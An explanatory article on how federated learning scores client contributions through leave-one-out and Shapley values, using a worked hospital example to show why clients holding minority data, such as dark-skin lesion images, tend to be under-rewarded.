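# How federated learning measures contribution, and why clients with minority data are under-rewarded

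## Federated learning, paid participation and two kinds of fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold and do not pool. Each owner, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They proposed the method for phones, whose photographs and typed messages are good training material but often too private to copy to a data centre. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted it.

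Organisations that build a model together have to decide what each one gets in return. Their data differ in quantity and quality, and taking part costs money. Researchers have therefore proposed many schemes in which the server measures each client's contribution and rewards the client accordingly. But the usual measures can give low scores to clients whose patients or users belong to groups that are rare in the federation.

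### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients, at random in the Google design, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each of these clients works through its own examples in small batches. For each batch, it adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch, called the loss. It may go through its whole dataset several times. It then sends back an update, which is either the adjusted parameters or their difference from the ones it received. The server averages the updates into a new shared model for the next round.

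The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, is the usual starting point for later work. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, all the clients together hold $n$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$. If every client takes part, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

A client with a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight, because the aim is a low average loss over all $n$ examples, each counting the same whichever client holds it.

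Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a bad model. The Google team trained two networks on 600 handwritten digits each. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly, but when they started from the same parameters, the average performed better than either network. This is why each round of federated learning begins by sending every client the same model.

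In a hypothetical federation of four hospitals, A, B and C each hold 300 photographs of skin lesions, all from light-skinned patients, and D holds 100, all from dark-skinned patients. FedAvg gives A, B and C a weight of 0.3 each and D a weight of 0.1. If a parameter starts the round at 1.0, and training raises it to 1.2 at A, B and C but lowers it to 0.2 at D, its new value is 3 × 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.10. The parameter rises even though training at D changed it four times as much as training at any other hospital. Photographs like D's are minority data, meaning data from a class or group of people that is scarce across the whole federation. D is therefore a minority-data client, and A, B and C are majority-data clients.

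If someone shuffled all 1,000 photographs and dealt them out at random, every hospital would hold a representative sample. Such data is IID, which stands for independent and identically distributed. Real clients hold non-IID data, meaning the distribution differs from one client to the next. In the worst case, the server can learn nothing useful about the loss on everyone's data from the loss on one client's.

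The differences between clients' data can be obvious or subtle. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations. One, from oncology, described how CT scans vary across hospitals, from the number of scans to how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye. Speech data differs more obviously. Apple's detector for the phrase "Hey Siri", one of the early uses described in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), is trained on phones, and each phone mostly picks up its owner's voice and accent. The mix of accents may also change with the time of day, since, as McMahan and colleagues point out, speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times.

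### What a client gives and what it gets

Federated learning on phones is limited mainly by the connection. The Google team assumed that phones would upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and that owners would let them take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi. FedAvg makes each phone compute more between uploads, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a baseline in which clients send one gradient per round.

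Organisations also spend staff time. The costs listed in *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), a proposal for hospital AI systems that learn from one another, include clinicians' hours for checking quality and compliance with governance rules. Before training starts, the partners have to agree on file formats and terminology. A client in finance told Kuo and colleagues that what one party calls "address" another calls "location". Organisations have also already paid to gather the data. The drug company Eli Lilly values the datasets behind its own models at more than $1 billion.

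Clients also give up some privacy by taking part, even though their raw data stay with them. If a model works from simple word counts, an update computed on one person's messages reveals exactly which words that person typed. Recovering the words from a denser network's update is harder but still possible.

In return the client gets the shared model, which can be very valuable. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) studied small hospital federations by training models with and without each hospital and testing them on that hospital's own patients. Leaving a hospital out lowered accuracy for its patients by as much as 34.4 percentage points on heart data and 42.0 points on skin images. But the gain depends on how the server combines the updates. In one skin-image experiment, the server used a weighted median instead of an average, and one centre held more than half the weight, so the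 median always matched that centre's update. The other five centres lost between 0.0 and 0.7 points by leaving.

In standard federated learning, every client receives the same model however much it contributes, so even a valuable model gives clients little incentive to work hard for it. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, treat this as a game in which each client wants to reach a target accuracy at the lowest cost, and each update helps everyone but imposes a cost on its contributor. They prove that without coordination, even the best stable outcome can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation, and that there may be no stable outcome in which each client follows a fixed plan.

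A free-rider takes the model, or the reward, and contributes little or nothing. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to send the server's own model back unchanged. A client that fears detection can add a little noise first, or subtract one round's shared model from the next and submit the difference as its own work. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya also expect that hospitals with good data may be unwilling to spend computing power and risk their patients' privacy to benefit partners with poor data. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) argue that when the strongest contributors see others get the same reward for contributing less, they lose interest and leave, which makes the model worse. These are predictions about how self-interested clients would behave, but the interviews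 lend them some support, since clients did worry that partners with the least or worst data stood to gain the most.

### Who pays, and for what

Whether anyone can pay clients individually depends on the kind of federation. Cross-device federations are made up of phones and similar devices, and cross-silo federations are made up of organisations. According to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, cross-device federations can have millions of clients, while cross-silo federations usually have no more than a hundred. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives two as the minimum for cross-silo federations.

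Paying a million phone owners by contribution makes little sense, because each phone adds too little to measure and joins only a few rounds, and the company that runs the server usually has its users already. When the clients are organisations, there are few of them, they sign contracts, and each may hold enough data to change the result. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) notes that participants in such federations may expect compensation.

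Clients are seldom paid according to a contribution score. All the projects that Kuo and colleagues heard about in interviews run on legal contracts between organisations that already have a relationship. Usually the partners are of similar size, contribute roughly equally and all receive the final model. The clients and software suppliers knew of no pressing reason to use the scoring methods in the research literature. Kuo and colleagues found only one real-world use of these methods, by academic researchers who estimated contributions on a system separate from the clients' network.

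Other deals reward participants simply for taking part. Lilly's TuneLab pays biotech companies in kind, with free use of its drug-discovery models, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026). In exchange, the companies train those models further on their own data and return the updates. The US National Cancer Institute (2026) is funding four institutions this year to combine model adaptations that each has trained locally.

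One close relative of federated learning does pay participants according to their measured contribution. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over the open internet and let anyone with suitable hardware join. A validator, which plays the server's part here, applied a participant's update to the model and compared the loss on a random sample of text before and after. Participants whose updates lowered the loss more earned more blockchain tokens, which had real value. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used the same mechanism to train a model sixty times larger, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of mostly public web text.

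These runs show that a live system can pay real money for measured improvement. They provide little evidence about rare data, because the participants bring computers and no data of their own, so none of them is in hospital D's position. The system assigns each participant a share of a common pool of text. It lowers the score of anyone whose update helps more on other text than on the assigned share, which suggests that the participant skipped the work or copied it. How to score clients who bring private data is still a research question, and the *1st Workshop on Incentives and Contribution Evaluation* (WICE) will address it in Reykjavík in May 2027.

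### Fair to clients, fair to patients

Most payment schemes aim at contribution fairness, which Shi and colleagues define as a payoff proportional to the client's contribution to the model. If the server has a budget $B$ and gives client $i$ the contribution score $c_i$, the client's payment is

$$r_i = B \cdot \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The score may be the number of examples a client reports, a measured gain in accuracy, or the Shapley value, which averages a client's added value over every order in which the clients could have joined. This definition of fairness allows any of these scores and requires only that payment be proportional to the one chosen, so a payment can count as fair even if the score is badly wrong.

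Some schemes do not reward participants in strict proportion to their scores. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, rewards grew with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest scorer. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten machines would combine them into one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones.

Group fairness requires a model to treat different groups of the people it is used on comparably. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) gives age, gender and race as the typical dividing lines. The simplest test is equal accuracy across groups. A stricter test, equalised odds, compares two error rates. A diagnostic model should catch a disease equally often among the sick of each group and raise false alarms equally often among the healthy. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and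 colleagues, 2024) cites as a standard example a skin cancer classifier that is trained by a worldwide federation and may work better on some skin colours than on others.

A scheme can satisfy either kind of fairness without the other. If the server in the hospital example divides €100,000 by number of photographs, A, B and C receive €30,000 each and D receives €10,000. Every hospital earns €100 per photograph, so the scheme is contribution-fair with photographs as the measure. But if the finished model classifies 90% of lesions correctly on light skin and 60% on dark skin, it misses group fairness by 30 percentage points, and the payments do not reflect this gap. Conversely, if a different training method brought both groups to 80% and the server paid each hospital €25,000, the model would be group-fair, but the payments would not be contribution-fair, because D would earn €250 per photograph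 and the others about €83.

Under a scheme that pays by volume, D receives little because it has the fewest photographs. D can also be paid least under schemes that pay for usefulness, even though it treats the patients on whom the model fails and so has the data the model most lacks. One would expect these schemes to pay D more, since scarce goods tend to be expensive.

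## Contribution as added accuracy: leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the test set

Most research on how to pay clients starts from the idea that a client's contribution is whatever its data added to the model's accuracy. To score this, the server needs a rule for dividing credit among clients whose data overlap, and a set of examples on which to measure accuracy. The theory is mostly about the rule, but the examples usually matter more for a minority-data client such as hospital D.

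### Utility and the test set

In game theory, a coalition is any subset of the participants. A utility function gives each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, which here is the quality of the model its members would train without the others. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that the right utility depends on the task. In federated learning, Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, knows of no published utility that isn't a standard measure of performance, usually accuracy or loss.

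The server computes accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept apart from the training data. In *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025), the test set is small and never leaves the server. Obtaining a test set is harder when the clients hold the data. The server could collect its own examples. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions that generative networks can instead produce synthetic examples resembling each client's data, which the server then combines. *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation* (2022) notes that there may be no test set that all the parties accept, and that any particular one may represent the data poorly.

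In the hospital example, A, B and C hold photographs of light skin and D holds photographs of dark skin. Suppose the model's accuracy on light skin depends only on how many of A, B and C took part: 0 with none of them, 0.6 with one, 0.8 with two and 0.9 with all three. The gains shrink because each new hospital's photographs largely repeat what the model has already learnt. On dark skin, accuracy is 0.8 if D took part and 0 if it did not. If a fraction $p$ of the test set shows dark skin, the utility of a coalition is

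$$v(S) = (1-p)\,a(S) + p\,b(S)$$

where $a(S)$ and $b(S)$ are its accuracies on light and dark skin. With $p$ = 0.05, the full federation reaches 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.895.

### Leave-one-out

The cheapest way to score a client is to ask how much worse the model would be without it. If $N$ is the set of all clients, the leave-one-out score of client $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

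Without A, accuracy on light skin drops from 0.9 to 0.8, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. B and C have the same score as A. Without D, the model loses all its accuracy on dark skin, but that lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

These scores add up to 0.325, while the four hospitals together achieved an accuracy of 0.895. The sum is lower because A, B and C can substitute for one another. If A alone leaves, B and C compensate. If A and B both leave, accuracy falls by 0.285, which is 1.5 times the sum of their scores.

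A leave-one-out score falls to zero when the data overlaps enough with what others hold. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) uses a toy dataset of eight training points in four clusters of three, two, two and one, where the model classifies a cluster correctly if it has seen at least one point from it. Only the point that is alone in its cluster scores above zero, since removing any other point changes nothing. Leave-one-out therefore favors clients whose data nobody else holds. It can also be unreliable in practice, because training is partly random and the effect of removing one contributor can be smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data.

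### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed another way to divide a joint result in 1953. Imagine that the clients join one at a time, and credit each with the rise in utility at the moment it joins. The rise depends on who is already there, so average it over every possible order. With $n$ clients there are $n!$ orders, and the Shapley value of client $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[\, v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \,\big]$$

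where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of clients that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The quantity in brackets is the client's marginal contribution to that coalition. Many orders put the same clients ahead of $i$, so one can also sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

With four hospitals, the fraction in this formula is 1/4 when no other hospital has joined, 1/12 for each coalition of one or two others, and 1/4 when all three others have joined. There are three coalitions of one and three of two, so each coalition size carries a quarter of the total weight. Leave-one-out uses only the quarter for the coalition of all three others.

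The accuracy hospital A adds on light skin depends only on its place among A, B and C in each order. A comes first in a third of the orders and adds 0.6, second in a third and adds 0.2, and last in a third and adds 0.1, for an average of 0.3. Light skin makes up 95% of the test set, so A's Shapley value is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. D adds 0.8 on dark skin wherever it comes in the order, so its value is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The four values add up to 0.895, the accuracy of the full model. D's share is 4.5%, so if the server divides €100,000 in proportion, D receives about €4,500 and each of the others about €31,800. D received €10,000 when the server paid by the number of photographs.

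The calculation requires $v(S)$ for all 16 coalitions of the four hospitals, and in principle each one requires training a separate model. With 20 clients there are more than a million coalitions. Real systems estimate the scores instead, mostly by reusing updates from a single training run.

### What the axioms guarantee

Four properties, which game theorists call axioms, set the Shapley value apart:

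- Efficiency. The scores add up to the utility of the full federation.
- Symmetry. Two clients that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player. A client that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- Additivity. If the utility is a sum of two utilities, each client's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

Efficiency needs a small adjustment in practice, because an untrained model can be right by luck. In the three-client example of *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), an untrained classifier of handwritten digits gets one in ten right, so the clients divide only the accuracy above 0.1. Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states the theorem with three axioms, because its efficiency axiom also covers the null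 player.

The theorem is often quoted loosely in machine learning. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), which applies the Shapley value to training data, lists three conditions for an equitable score: null player, symmetry and additivity. It incorrectly states that leave-one-out fails to meet these conditions and that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, satisfies them. Leave-one-out meets all three. It gives zero to a client that never changes the utility and equal scores to interchangeable clients, and when the utility is a sum of two parts, each client's score is the sum of its scores on those parts. However, it lacks efficiency, as the missing 0.57 in the hospital example shows. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, also satisfies the three conditions without being efficient. The case for the Shapley value over its rivals therefore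 depends on requiring scores to add up to the whole. That requirement is reasonable when there is a fixed sum to share out, but harder to justify when the server only wants to know which client's departure would reduce the utility most.

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value rank the hospitals in the example differently. If dark skin makes up 20% of the test set, the Shapley value is 0.24 for each of A, B and C and 0.16 for D, so D ranks last. But overall accuracy falls by 0.16 if D leaves and by only 0.08 if A leaves. A server that dropped the hospital with the lowest Shapley value would therefore lose the most accuracy.

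Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this point in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Without restrictions on the utility function, choosing data by Shapley value can be no better than choosing at random. The method works perfectly for one class of utility functions, roughly those in which each piece of data adds a fixed amount whatever else is present, but overlapping clients such as A, B and C break that pattern.

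Clients with equal scores are not necessarily interchangeable either, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes for data points. At a dark-skin share of 27%, A and D have the same Shapley value, 0.218, but losing A would lower accuracy by only a third of that amount, while losing D would lower it by the full 0.218.

The larger limit is that the axioms cover only how to divide a utility that someone has already chosen. They still hold if the test set contains no dark skin, and D is then a null player whose only fair score under them is zero. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly what their data score. They stress that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data, and that data worth little in one context may be worth a lot in another.

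### Why the share of rare cases decides the score

When the dark-skin share of the test set changes, the four hospitals' data and the model stay exactly the same. The scores change a great deal:

| Dark skin in the test set | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of D | D's share of the total | Leave-one-out score of A | Leave-one-out score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.285 | 0.04 | 4.5% | 0.095 | 0.04 |
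| 10% | 0.27 | 0.08 | 9% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 18% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 27% | 0.218 | 0.218 | 25% | 0.073 | 0.218 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 47% | 0.05 | 0.40 |

D scores the same under both methods, because no other hospital can replace it at any stage, but A scores higher under the Shapley value. Leave-one-out counts only the 0.1 that A adds when B and C are already there. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which A arrives early, before its photographs are redundant, which raises its score on light skin from 0.1 to 0.3. Dark skin therefore has to make up 27% of the test set for D to draw level with A under the Shapley value, compared with 11% under leave-one-out.

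Both methods are defensible. A's patients might argue that their hospital could have taken the model to 0.6 without B or C, and that it would be odd to give it little credit because they had similar data. D's patients might answer that the federation already has B and C and is rewarding what A adds now.

The pattern in the table follows from additivity. Overall accuracy is an average over test examples, so it splits into parts by group. *CS-Shapley* (2022) makes the same split for a single class, where the correct answers inside the class and those outside it add up to overall accuracy. If group $g$ makes up a fraction $q_g$ of the test set and $v_g(S)$ is coalition $S$'s accuracy on that group alone, then

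$$v(S) = \sum_g q_g\, v_g(S) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \phi_i(v) = \sum_g q_g\, \phi_i(v_g)$$

A client's score is the sum of its scores on each group, $\phi_i(v_g)$, weighted by that group's share of the test set, $q_g$. For D, this is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The same holds for leave-one-out, and for loss as well as accuracy, since loss is also an average over examples. It does not hold for measures that are not averages, such as the gap in accuracy between two groups. The group scores depend on the clients' data and on how the model learns, but the weights depend only on who assembled the test set.

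### When scarcity cancels out

If D's photographs are scarce, one might expect each of them to be worth more. Brajovic and colleagues show in their cluster model why this need not happen. A training example adds something only if it is the first of its cluster to join. In a cluster of $n_k$ examples, each has a chance of $1/n_k$ of being first, and the one that comes first adds the accuracy on all of that cluster's test examples. If these are a fraction $q_k$ of the test set, the Shapley value of each example is

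$$\phi = \frac{q_k}{n_k}$$

The credit for a small cluster is split among fewer examples, which raises the value of each. But if the test set has the same mix as the training data, $q_k$ shrinks in proportion to $n_k$, cancelling this gain, and every example has the same value. If every cluster instead makes up an equal share of the test set, an example's value is inversely proportional to the size of its cluster.

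The hospital example comes close to this result. D holds a tenth of the photographs. If dark skin also makes up a tenth of the test set, D's value is 0.0008 per photograph and A's is 0.0009, and D would receive about €9,000 of the €100,000. Averaging over the 24 orders therefore gives almost the same answer as counting photographs. D would receive even less if the test set had a smaller share of dark-skin cases than the training data, which could happen if the server takes its test photographs from one clinic with mostly light-skinned patients.

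A minority-data client can also lose credit because its data affect the model's accuracy on other groups, or because other clients' data affect accuracy on its own group. The example favoured D by assuming that a model trained without it recognises no lesions on dark skin. A model trained on light skin would probably recognise some of them. Suppose it gets half of them right with any of A, B and C, and 0.8 of them once D has joined. D now adds 0.8 on dark skin only in the quarter of orders where it comes first, and 0.3 in the rest. Its average contribution on dark skin falls from 0.8 to 0.425, and A, B and C share the remaining 0.375. Dark-skin images must then make up half the test set for D to match A under the Shapley value, and a quarter under leave-one-out.

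D does worse if its data pull the model away from the majority. For example, D might lower accuracy on light skin by 0.06 whenever A, B or C is in the coalition, with the other original figures unchanged. At least one of them joins before D in three quarters of the orders, so D's score on light skin is −0.045. With 5% dark skin in the test set, D's total score is 0.95 × (−0.045) + 0.05 × 0.8, or about −0.003. The score is negative even though D has raised accuracy on dark skin from 0 to 0.8. D would owe money if the server paid in proportion to scores and did not cut them off at zero.

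Whether this is unfair depends on what the test set is for. If one dermatology patient in twenty has dark skin, accuracy on a test set with 5% dark-skinned patients is the chance that the model diagnoses the next patient correctly. This measure counts every patient equally, and there is a decent argument for paying hospitals on that basis. Anyone who puts group fairness first will want each group to count equally, and on that view D is badly underpaid at 5%. People on both sides could accept all of Shapley's axioms and still disagree. Several researchers have tried to change the weights so that rare classes count for more.

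### Values for patients and faces

The experiments in Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* are the best-known early evidence on how these scores treat different groups of people, and the paper's title is now the usual name for the method. The experiments used pooled data, not federated training. But Ghorbani and Zou let a "source" be either one example or a set of examples, so a client's dataset can be treated as a single source.

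The closest match to a federation that includes clients with minority data is an experiment on hospital readmission. Ghorbani and Zou sorted patients into 146 groups by combinations of age, gender and race, trained a model on 60,000 of them to predict who would return to hospital, and estimated the Shapley value of each group. Older patients had higher values than younger ones, women tended to have higher values than men, and racial minorities had lower values.

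This result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The values are for whole groups, and Ghorbani and Zou do not report adjusting them for size, so a group with few patients would get a low value even if each patient in it were worth as much as any other. The model was also only 58.4% accurate on a task balanced so that guessing would give about 50%. There was little credit to divide, and a difference between two small groups could easily be noise. Still, payment would go to the client, not the patient, so a hospital that served one of these small groups would get the low score whatever the cause.

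A second experiment used data from real institutions. The UK Biobank, a large British health study, recruited volunteers through 22 centres, and Ghorbani and Zou valued each centre's data for predicting colon, skin and breast cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, which they attribute to its unusual patients. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients who developed it did not differ significantly in age from those who did not.

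If so, Nottingham would be a real case of the hospital example, in which a centre gets a negative score because its patients differ from everyone else's. But Ghorbani and Zou offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. The colon cancer data had 3,180 training patients, an average of about 145 per centre. An age difference that is obvious among thousands of people can easily fail to reach significance among 145. Ghorbani and Zou also did not test whether the model served Nottingham's own patients better with or without the centre's data, which one would need to know to call the score unfair.

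The Biobank centres' scores also depended on the type of model. For ten kinds of cancer, Ghorbani and Zou compared the rankings of the 22 centres under logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The average rank correlation between two types of model was between about 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings, though in one case it was slightly negative. If pay followed these scores, a centre could move from near the top of the pay scale to near the bottom because of the choice of model.

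In an experiment with faces, Ghorbani and Zou trained most of a network on a large set of celebrity pictures, then trained it to classify gender on a smaller collection in which only 21% of the people were women and 5% were black. They measured its accuracy on a benchmark with equal numbers of people from each combination of sex and skin colour. Every training photograph with a negative Shapley value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth of the photographs were all of women. When they removed the negative photographs and weighted the rest in proportion to their value, accuracy on 400 other faces from the benchmark rose from 84.1% to 91.5%.

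The scarce data did receive a premium here, as the formula $q_k/n_k$ predicts when the groups have equal shares of the test set but unequal shares of the training data. Ghorbani and Zou did not also value the same photographs on a test set that was 79% male, so we cannot tell how much of the premium came from the balanced test set and how much from the photographs. The improvement in accuracy is a more solid result, and it means the values were useful for finding what the model lacked.

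### Later evidence on rare examples

*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) valued individual examples, which removes the problem of group size. It used nine public tabular datasets, again pooled. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of which had run successfully, two common estimates of the Shapley value gave the rare failures lower values than the successes. In a contraception survey, the few women with many children often got lower values too. Discarding the fifth of the data with the lowest values worsened the balance between classes in most of the datasets.

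These values are per example, and in the cluster model of Brajovic and colleagues they should be equal if the test set has the same mix as the training data. They were not equal, which suggests that one of the other effects lowers the value of real rare examples, most likely the harm they do to accuracy on the common class. A few failed simulations may shift the model's boundary enough to misclassify some successes without teaching the model to recognise failures reliably. Naggita and LaChance did not test this explanation, but they found that a class-wise version of the Shapley value, which separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on others, brought the two classes' values much closer together.

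They also found that routine data cleaning changed the scores. They deleted some entries from the tables, filled the gaps with each of twelve standard methods and recomputed the values each time. In one comparison, the rankings under two of the methods had a correlation of only 0.32. The buyer usually does the cleaning, and so could choose whichever method made the data cheapest. Naggita and LaChance conclude that leave-one-out and Shapley scores, used naively, are unsuitable for setting fair prices. Their evidence supports this for individual examples, but less clearly for a whole hospital, since errors in the values of hundreds of examples may partly cancel.

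### Noise in the test set

The quality of the test examples matters as well as their mix of cases. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) left the training data and the model alone and added random noise to the features of the test examples, as someone might do to protect the privacy of the people in them. The training examples' values moved together towards zero. Their average fell, they bunched more closely, and fewer of them were positive. The same thing happened on an artificial dataset and on six real ones, including data on credit card defaults and on speech sounds.

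The experiment used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test example based on the five training examples most similar to it. Noise moves the test example, so its neighbours change and credit goes to different training data. For a test example near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions increasingly cancel out, which narrows the range of values. For one well inside its class, the prediction stays the same but the credit is spread differently, which accounts for most of the drop in the number of positive values. The average falls partly because the values must add up to the model's performance, which is usually worse on noisy examples.

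If every score shrank by the same proportion, payments would not change, because the server pays each client according to its share of the total. But training examples whose values went from positive to negative would stop earning anything, and a client with many of them would be paid less for reasons unrelated to its data. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread of the scores and the original fraction of positive ones. It uses measurements from the clean test set, so a server that has only the noisy version cannot apply it as it stands.

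They did not test what happens when the noise affects one group more than another, but we can estimate the effect using the additivity rule. In the hospital example, if the light-skin test photographs are sharp and the dark-skin ones are poorly lit, accuracy on dark skin will be lower for every coalition. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for coalitions that include D, D's Shapley value at a 5% share drops from 0.04 to 0.025, although its training photographs have not changed.

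## Estimating contribution round by round during training

Exact Shapley values require training a separate model for every coalition of clients, which *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* calls the retraining game. With 100 clients there are about 10³⁰ coalitions, and every extra training run would make the clients compute and send new updates. Federated methods therefore score clients during the actual training run, using the updates the server has already received.

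The studies that introduced the main methods measured how fast the methods run, how closely their scores match a reference, or how accurate a model they help train. None reported scores separately for clients that hold a rare class, so one has to work out from the formulas how the methods score a client like hospital D.

### Rebuilding models from stored updates

At the end of a round, the server holds the shared model $M$ that it sent out and the update $\Delta_i$ that came back from each client. It can estimate the model that coalition $S$ would have made in that round by averaging only the updates from $S$:

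$$M_S = M + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\, \Delta_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds and $n_S$ is the total for the coalition. The server tests each rebuilt model, calculates every client's Shapley value for the round and adds up each client's values across rounds. The clients do no extra work. As *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) points out, this sum assumes that the gains in different rounds are roughly independent. However, each round starts from the model that earlier rounds produced.

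Rebuilding measures how much a coalition's updates would improve a model that everyone has already helped to train, whereas retraining measures what the coalition could achieve from scratch. Because of this difference, rebuilding can turn D's score negative.

Suppose that partway through training the shared model classifies 80% of lesions correctly on light skin and 50% on dark skin. D trains it on dark skin only, which raises accuracy on dark skin to 80% but lowers accuracy on light skin to 60%. In the coalition of D alone, D's update has full weight. If 5% of the test set shows dark skin, overall accuracy falls from 0.785 to 0.61, a loss of 0.175. Suppose also that if any other hospital joins before D, its update protects accuracy on light skin, so D adds 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to overall accuracy. D comes first in a quarter of the orders, so its score for the round is (−0.175 + 3 × 0.015)/4,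 or about −0.03, even though D improved the model that the server built. Hospital A's update may damage accuracy on dark skin in the same way, but that can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Under retraining, D alone would start from an untrained model and have no accuracy on light skin to lose.

### Clients that sit out a round

Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020) formalized round-by-round scoring as the federated Shapley value in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*. In each round, a selected client's score is its ordinary Shapley value, calculated only among the clients selected for that round and from the utilities of the rebuilt models. Every other client scores zero. The scores in each round add up to that round's improvement in utility, so the clients' totals across all rounds add up to the utility of the final model.

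In one experiment, the server trained a model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, picking 10 of 100 clients at random in each of 25 rounds. Each client had a 7% chance of never being picked, in which case it would earn nothing, regardless of its data. Although every client runs the same risk, data from a patient group treated at only one hospital may earn no credit at all. If a group is spread over 90 hospitals, the others will still earn some credit for its data when six are never picked.

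Wang and colleagues found that the total gain per round shrinks as training goes on, which inflates the scores of clients that the server happens to pick early. When they rescaled each round's scores to the same size, clients with wrong labels became easier to spot, but the scores no longer added up to the model's utility. Late selection should hurt D less than A, because only D can teach the model about dark skin and most of that gain remains when D is selected. If the model forgets dark skin in rounds without D, the clients in those rounds lose credit and D can earn credit for teaching it again.

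Wang and colleagues reported the closest thing to a measurement of this. They tested whether contribution scores identified the least useful clients by removing the lowest-scoring ones and retraining the model. When each client held only about two kinds of digit, simple leave-one-out scores did better than the federated Shapley value as long as few clients were removed. Clients that the server had rarely picked were also more likely to have negative scores than when the data was IID, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this bias made the federated Shapley value do worse. Every digit was about equally common in the federation, though, so the experiment concerns rarely selected clients rather than clients with rare data.

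### Filling in the missing utilities

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, objected that the federated Shapley value breaks the symmetry axiom. They gave two of ten clients identical data, trained for 10 rounds with three random clients in each round, and repeated the experiment 50 times. In 65% of the runs, the lower of the two clients' scores was less than half the higher one.

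Fan and colleagues' correction, the completed federated Shapley value, estimates what the absent clients would have added. The utilities form a table with a row for each round and a column for each coalition. With three of ten clients present, the server can fill in only 8 of the 1,024 entries in a row. Fan and colleagues assign a short list of numbers to each round and another to each coalition, and estimate each missing utility by multiplying the two lists term by term and summing. They choose the numbers that best fit the known entries, a technique that recommender systems use to fill gaps in ratings. The method requires the server to include every client in at least one round. On all four datasets they tested, the twins' scores came out closer together.

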